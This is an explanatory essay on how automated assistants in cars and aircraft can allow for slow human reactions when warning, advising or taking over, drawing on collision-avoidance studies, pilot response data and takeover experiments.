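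This reply fails if there is no earlier moment to warn the person. Uber's system determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By the lognormal fit, only about 2% of reading drivers would have taken over within that time, not counting the time to brake, so the car had to act by itself. But this justifies acting only in that emergency. The driver may want to brake a minute later, with plenty of time, so the low weight is no reason to disable the pedal permanently. An assistant that considers only the present event would miss this. Heitzig and Potham's measure adds up power over time, so it at least includes the later loss.

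Earlier warnings may not help either if the assistant values only the outcome. If it can change lanes safely 99% of the time and the driver can do so 82% of the time, it will prefer to change lanes itself. Warning the driver two seconds earlier would raise the driver's figure to 95%, still below 99%. The driver keeps the option only if the assistant also values their ability to choose. Du and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a robot helping someone along a blocked hallway could clear a path or carry them. Either would get the person to the end, but only clearing a path leaves them the main actor. The constant c in their reward formula determines how much this counts.

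Removing an option can even improve a person's score. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would limit the number of choices it offers, because people make more mistakes with a longer list. The best number in their example is:

number of options ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

Here β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the robot would offer about six options. Time pressure could strengthen this effect, because people also choose more slowly among more alternatives. If an assistant shortened the list, it would make sense to drop the slow options first, and an earlier warning might not be enough to keep them on the list.

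The assistant's own behaviour may also lower the weight. California's test drivers, for example, responded more slowly as their cars covered more miles. If an assistant takes over whenever a person's weight is low, the person gets less practice and may become slower. The assistant would then measure a lower weight and take over more often. Even if each decision was right given the data at the time, the person could end up unable to use options they once had. Neither Du and colleagues nor Heitzig and Potham test this, but an assistant that updates its response model from experience would be at risk of it.

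Nuclear practice suggests a way to avoid some of these problems. *Criteria for safety-related operator actions* distinguishes required actions, which the plant's design relies on, from optional ones. Optional actions may improve how the safety systems perform, but the consequences must be acceptable even if operators don't take those actions. An unreliable action can therefore still be worth having as an optional one.

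An assistant could treat a slow person's options in the same way, using the weight to decide what to rely on while leaving the controls connected. This would work for most options, but a late action can do harm. A driver who grabs the wheel halfway through an automatic swerve might steer back towards the lorry. The United Nations regulation therefore lets a car weaken or block a steering input that would cause a collision. An assistant with the same power would need a strict time limit on using it.

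## How should an assistant act when the person may be too slow?

An assistant that expects a late response can warn the person earlier, use fewer words, slow the vehicle or act by itself. It can also leave the person in charge and accept the risk. Early warnings are more often false, short ones explain less, and slowing down disrupts other traffic. An assistant that acts by itself may be wrong about the hazard or about what the person wanted.

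The assistant can compare options at one moment by weighting each according to the chance of using it in time, but it also has to decide when to act. If it waits, the hazard may disappear or the person may respond. If neither happens, there is less time left.

### Comparing the choices over time

A common tool for such problems is the Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions with uncertain results. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state, and the costs. The best action comes from working backwards from the end. With k steps left, the expected cost of taking action a in state s is:

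J_k(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × min J_(k−1)(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost and T is the probability that s′ comes next. The minimum is the expected cost of the best action a′ from s′, and the sum covers every possible s′. To include a person, the designer adds to the state whether the person has started to respond. The response model then gives the probability that the person starts in the next step.

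Suppose a car will reach something on the road in ten seconds. There is a 20% chance that it is a real obstacle, and the sensors will show whether it is in three seconds. A driver who hears a warning has a 1/6 chance of responding at once, and another 1/6 chance after each further second. They must respond with at least two seconds left. A crash counts as a loss of 1, and the disturbance from a warning counts as a loss of 0.01.

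If the car warns the driver now, the driver has nine chances to respond and misses them all 19.4% of the time. The expected loss is 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.194 ≈ 0.049. If the car waits and warns only about a real obstacle, the driver has six chances and misses them all 33.5% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.01 + 0.335) ≈ 0.069. The table also gives the expected losses under two other assumptions.

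| Assumption | Warn now | Wait three seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The driver has a 1/6 chance of responding each second | 0.049 | 0.069 |
| The driver always responds after exactly five seconds | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| As in the first row, but the car brakes if the driver is late, at a cost of 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The average delay is five seconds in every row. An assistant that treats the average as certain will wait, because it expects the driver to respond just in time. Once it allows for slower drivers, warning early is better. If the car can brake by itself, waiting is better again, because a late response no longer leads to a crash.

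A constant chance of responding is also easier to compute with than a fixed delay, which requires the state to include every action still waiting to take effect. *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018), which gives a game-playing program a human-like delay, explains that the delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions raised to the power of the delay in steps. Five actions and a delay of five steps give 3,125 times as many states.

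### Advising pilots who may respond late

All large transport aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. TCAS can only advise, so the pilots have to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS times its advice on the assumption that pilots respond after five seconds (Londner and Moss, 2018, *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*).

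Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer (2011), in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, designed an alternative that allows for variation. In their model, a pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6 as soon as the advice appears, and with the same probability each second after that. The average delay is again five seconds, but by then the pilot has had six chances. The share of pilots who still have not responded is:

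(5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33

After ten seconds, 13% have still not responded.

When the advice changes, the pilot starts to follow the new advice with probability 1/4 each second, or after three seconds on average. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tried two versions of what the pilot does before then. In one, the pilot follows no advice, and in the other, a pilot who was descending keeps descending even though the advice is now to climb. The second version leads to a policy that reverses its advice in more situations, to leave time for the pilot to stop doing the wrong thing.

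The planner's penalties determine how readily it gives advice. The penalty is 1 for a near collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 m) horizontally and 100 feet (30 m) vertically. It is 0.01 for the first alert, 0.01 for reversing the advice, and 0.009 for telling the pilot to climb or descend faster.

The system cannot observe directly whether the pilot is following its advice. It has to infer this from the aircraft's vertical speed, which also varies at random. Each second, it updates a set of probabilities, called a belief, using Bayes' rule. Suppose the system has just advised a climb, so there is a 1/6 chance that the pilot is responding. The aircraft's vertical speed then changes in a way that is four times as likely if the pilot is responding as if they are not. The updated probability is:

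(1/6 × 4) / (1/6 × 4 + 5/6 × 1) ≈ 0.44

If the evidence in the next second is equally strong, the probability rises to about 0.82, allowing for the chance that the pilot has only just started. The system then uses this probability to choose the advice with the lowest expected loss.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer follow one simulated encounter. After 19 seconds, the system advised a descent because that had the lowest expected cost (0.044, compared with 0.046 for giving no advice and 0.055 for advising a climb). Two seconds later, it advised a faster descent. The simulated pilot began to respond three seconds after that, and the aircraft passed 441 feet (134 m) apart vertically. In the same encounter, TCAS first advised a descent six seconds later than the new system, too late to prevent a near collision.

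They then simulated half a million encounters from a model based on nine months of radar recordings. The table shows near collisions per 100,000 encounters. The first column of results gives a range because they had two designs for variable delays, one for each version of how pilots handle changed advice.

| How the simulated pilots responded | Designed for variable delays | Designed for a fixed delay | TCAS |
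|---|---|---|---|
| Variable delay, following no advice just after a change | 7.2–7.9 | 14.0 | 26.9 |
| Variable delay, following the old advice just after a change | 6.5–6.7 | 9.3 | 20.6 |
| Fixed delay | 5.9–7.3 | 5.8 | 11.3 |

The fixed-delay design did well when pilots had the delay it assumed. When pilots followed no advice just after the advice changed, it had nearly twice as many near collisions as the designs for variable delays. Those designs did only slightly worse than the fixed-delay design when pilots responded on time, so it seems safer to assume too much variation in delay than too little. All three new designs also did better than TCAS, and they gave advice in 12–13% of encounters, compared with 48% for TCAS. But the simulation left out realistic sensor errors, and every simulated pilot would eventually respond if the advice stayed the same.

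### Pilots who do not respond

Many real pilots do not follow the advice. Londner and Moss studied 80,955 encounters recorded by radars between 2008 and 2016, mostly near large US airports. They counted a response if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. Pilots responded 56% of the time, or 62% excluding approaches to parallel runways. If pilots had a 1/6 chance of starting to respond each second, about 95% would have started within 15 seconds.

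The measure is imperfect. A pilot who was already descending at 500 feet per minute counts as following advice to descend, even if they did nothing in response. A pilot who ignores the advice may also have a good reason. An earlier study cited by Londner and Moss found that 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude.

Pilots who do respond seem to vary less in how quickly they act than the 2011 model assumes. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023) cites flight recordings of 79 advisories from four European airlines, in which the average delay was close to five seconds and the standard deviation was about 1.5 seconds. The 2011 model has a standard deviation of 5.5 seconds, and its most likely delay is zero, which is impossible because a pilot has to hear the advice first.

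This matters when a pilot has been silent for a while. In the 2011 model, the chance of a response in the next second is always 1/6, however long the pilot has taken, so an assistant using it would keep waiting. Suppose instead that 38% of pilots never respond and the rest have normally distributed delays with a mean of five seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5. After eight seconds, only about 2% of the pilots who will respond are still silent, so there is a 96% chance that a silent pilot will never respond. An assistant using this second model would try something else. The model combines American and European data, so the 96% is only an illustration.

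The chance that a pilot responds also depends on the advice. Londner and Moss found that, excluding parallel approaches, pilots followed 58% of advisories to climb and 69% of those to descend. Suppose climbing would prevent 90% of collisions if the pilot did it, and descending would prevent 80%. At those response rates, advising a climb would prevent 52% and advising a descent 55%, so descending is the better advice even though climbing would prevent more collisions if pilots always complied.

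Using a single average response rate for every encounter can also make a system look safer than it is. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters twice, once with a 66% chance of a pilot response in every encounter and once with chances that varied by encounter but had the same average. Varying the chances raised the estimated risk by 21% when both aircraft had TCAS and by 11% when only one did, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. Part of this pattern may be misleading, because the response rates came from mostly safe encounters, in which pilots could often see the other aircraft.

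Designers worried early on that a system optimised for one model of the world might fail if the world behaved differently, and *Robustness of optimized collision avoidance logic to modeling errors* (2010) tested this. The concern still applies to ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS, which uses tables computed in advance from a probabilistic model much like the 2011 model. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* compares a development version of ACAS Xa with TCAS in simulations where pilots ignored 10% of initial advisories. Pilots' failure to respond added far more risk than the choice between the two systems. The risk was also much greater if pilots who ignored the first advisory ignored all later ones than if they reconsidered each time.

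### Choosing how much to say

A spoken warning takes time to deliver. In *Timing the Message*, Hsu, DeCastro and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car joining a motorway. An assistant could say "Slow down!" or "Ease off the gas, there's a car entering from your right." The researchers allow about 0.3 seconds per word, so the first warning takes 0.6 seconds and the second takes 3.3. At 30 m/s, the driver's car travels 81 metres further during the longer warning. But a driver who hears only "Slow down!" may brake too hard and be hit from behind.

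Word order matters as well as length. A driver can start to ease off after the first four words of the longer warning, which take 1.2 seconds. If the warning mentioned the other car first and gave the instruction last, the driver would have to wait the full 3.3 seconds to learn what to do.

Hsu and colleagues built a planner that accounts for reaction delay when choosing when to speak, what to tell the person to do, how many words to use and how soon the instruction becomes clear. In their model, the person understands the instruction, starts to follow it after a delay, and continues for some time. With a reaction delay of 0.6 seconds (two 0.3-second steps), a driver who hears "Slow down for incoming traffic" understands after two words and starts to slow down after 1.2 seconds, before the sentence ends. The planner learns by trial and error which messages lead to success.

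They tested it in three simulated settings:

- **Piloting:** A pilot lands a spacecraft among danger zones that only the assistant can see.
- **Driving:** A driver passes three places where other cars join the motorway without giving way.
- **Cooking:** A cook shares a kitchen where some of the workstations are already occupied.

Hsu and colleagues report that allowing for delays raised success rates by over 40% compared with methods that ignore them. In the piloting task, success rose from 22% for an assistant that assumed instant delivery and response to 97% for one that allowed for both delays. In the driving task, it rose from 28% to 93%. Most of the gain came from allowing for the time it takes to speak, which alone raised success to 94% in piloting and 87% in driving. The cooking task was a demonstration, so it has no success rates.

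The experiments used computer programs in place of people, and a language model estimated how much a listener would understand after each word. Some of the results also follow from the researchers' assumptions. In the driving task, for instance, longer messages made the simulated driver follow the instruction for longer, so it is not surprising that the assistant did slightly better when it could use them (97% compared with 93%).

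Better timing could not make up for a slow pilot. When the reaction delay rose from two steps to three, success in the piloting task fell to 11%, even with an assistant trained on that delay. Three steps last only 0.9 seconds, while Green estimates that an attentive driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to a surprise. The game may allow less time to react than driving does, but an assistant like this would need testing with real people before anyone relied on it.

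### Giving the driver more time

An automated car could fit its time budget for takeover to each driver instead of giving everyone the same number of seconds. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) propose adding a buffer to the driver's predicted takeover time. The buffer is 6.35 seconds for predictions of three seconds or less and 5.30 seconds for longer ones.

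The rule comes from a simulator experiment in which 57 people each took over in nine scenarios that combined three levels of traffic with three levels of a memory task. The car drove itself at 100 km/h and gave them seven seconds to get past a collision ahead. Nobody crashed, but in heavier traffic drivers braked harder and felt less satisfied and more at risk. The memory task had less effect. Most measures of the takeover were best with a buffer of five or six seconds, and drivers said they wanted more than seven seconds in total.

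But every driver in the experiment had seven seconds, so the buffer depended on how quickly the driver took over. Drivers with buffers of five or six seconds had taken over within two. They may have done better because they were quicker or more alert, and giving a slow driver the same buffer might not have the same effect. The experiment also could not show whether a buffer longer than seven seconds would be better still.

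The rule gives the driver with the magazine, whose predicted takeover time is 2.7 seconds, a budget of about nine seconds. A driver holding a phone with nothing urgent ahead has a predicted time of 4.3 seconds and would get 9.6. The United Nations regulation's ten seconds would cover both, so adapting the budget saves little here. The rule also has an odd jump, giving 9.3 seconds to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds but only 8.4 to one with a predicted time of 3.1.

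Liang and colleagues found that their rule matched the time budgets drivers wanted with an average error 13% smaller than that of a fixed seven-second budget. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds, so a fixed nine seconds would have been a harder test. The drivers also never experienced an adaptive budget.

The rule takes its prediction from separate models, so its usefulness depends on how accurately they predict for an individual driver. Liang and colleagues do not test this accuracy. The regression by Zhang and colleagues suggests that individual prediction is difficult, since it predicts even group averages only roughly, and individuals vary further. A generous buffer absorbs much of the error. If drivers who are reading take 2.7 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, only about one in 20 would have less than four seconds of the nine-second budget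 left after taking over.

Liang and colleagues intend their method for non-urgent situations. If the hazard is already close, the car can't warn the driver any earlier, but it can slow down. In the lorry example, gentle braking from the moment of the chime would give the driver 6.8 seconds to start braking firmly instead of 3.5. The share of reading drivers who could stop in time would rise from about 80% to about 99%. If the alarm is false and the driver takes over after 2.7 seconds, the car will have lost 19 km/h, which is a nuisance for the traffic behind, but the driver can speed up again.

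### Acting at the last moment

Sometimes a person cannot respond even to a perfect warning. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in tight turns, or concentrate so hard on a target that they fly into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that 75% of F-16 pilot deaths happen when pilots fly into the ground while still in control of the aircraft. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) therefore takes over without waiting for the pilot.

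The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It starts a recovery "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. It can wait this long because it doesn't have to allow for a human reaction. Suppose an aircraft dives at 200 m/s at an angle of 30 degrees, losing 100 metres of height per second. If it pulls out with a net acceleration of 4 g, it loses about 140 metres before it levels off. An automatic system could wait until the aircraft was a little over 140 metres above the ground. A warning that gave the pilot two seconds to respond would have to sound at about 340 metres. Pilots attacking ground targets may deliberately fly lower than that, so they would hear the warning on many normal flights.

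The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both counts come from the system's developers, but they are fairly believable because the system triggers so late that a pilot who had not yet begun to recover had almost no time left. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that one of those saved was a trainee who had passed out. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first save came split seconds before impact, during a steep attack on a ground target.

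The late trigger probably also helps explain why pilots accept the system. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, says pilots are adamant about having final authority and that such a system might get in their way on airliners. Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter fleet, requires the system to activate only when it has to. It therefore hardly ever interrupts a manoeuvre the pilot could have completed safely, and Defence Blog reports that the pilot can override it. Its record of saving colleagues must help too. These reasons are plausible, but they come from descriptions of the design, not from surveys of pilots.

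Engineers are now adapting the idea to small civil aircraft. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) evaluates a NASA design on how well it prevents crashes and how often it interrupts normal flights, since pilots would soon turn off a system that constantly interrupted them, even if it prevented every crash.

### Acting too early and acting too late

The 2011 collision-avoidance study gives some idea of how many extra alerts come with warning pilots early. When pilots followed no advice just after a change, the best design for variable delays gave about 1,400 more first alerts per 100,000 encounters than the fixed-delay design and avoided about seven near collisions, or about 200 extra alerts for each near collision avoided. The planner's penalty for a near collision was only 100 times its penalty for an alert, so by that measure the extra alerts were not worthwhile. Most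 passengers would probably accept them, which suggests that the designers should have given alerts a smaller penalty.

False alarms can also make people less likely to respond. In the uncertain obstacle example, warning the driver early was better because it gave them more chances to respond, but four out of five of those warnings would be false. If drivers learned to take early warnings less seriously, and their chance of responding fell from 1/6 to below about 1/8 per second, waiting would be better. An assistant with a fixed model of how drivers respond would not detect this change. One that updates its model might warn slower drivers even earlier, which would make the problem worse.

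A person who does not respond to a warning may have decided not to follow it. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* cites a survey of 3,800 pilots in which the most common reason for not following an advisory, at 45%, was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. Another 15% said that the advisory ended before they could respond. An assistant that treats every silence as slowness will override people who chose not to follow the warning, sometimes because they have information that the assistant lacks. Some Airbus aircraft can already fly the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, which removes the reaction delay but also the time a pilot could have used to judge whether the advice was wrong.

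Waiting until the last moment reduces this conflict. The person keeps the choice while they still have time to act, so the assistant takes little of it away when it steps in. But this only works if the assistant can be sure of the hazard and of its own ability to deal with it. Auto GCAS has to avoid the ground, which is mapped and doesn't move, whereas a car has to predict what other people will do. A last-moment stop from 30 m/s also means braking hard for five seconds with traffic behind.

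It therefore makes sense for a car to start with the actions that are easiest to undo. A chime and gentle braking do little harm if the alarm is false, and the driver can cancel the braking with the accelerator. Hard braking or swerving can wait until the driver has almost no chance of acting in time.

Handing over control at that point would usually be the worst choice. In the example of the uncertain obstacle, a driver who first heard the warning three seconds before reaching the obstacle would have only two chances to respond, and would miss both 69% of the time. If the car stopped driving when it gave the warning, nobody would be in control for most of those three seconds. A car that warns this late should keep driving and brake by itself, unless a fault in the car caused the handoff.
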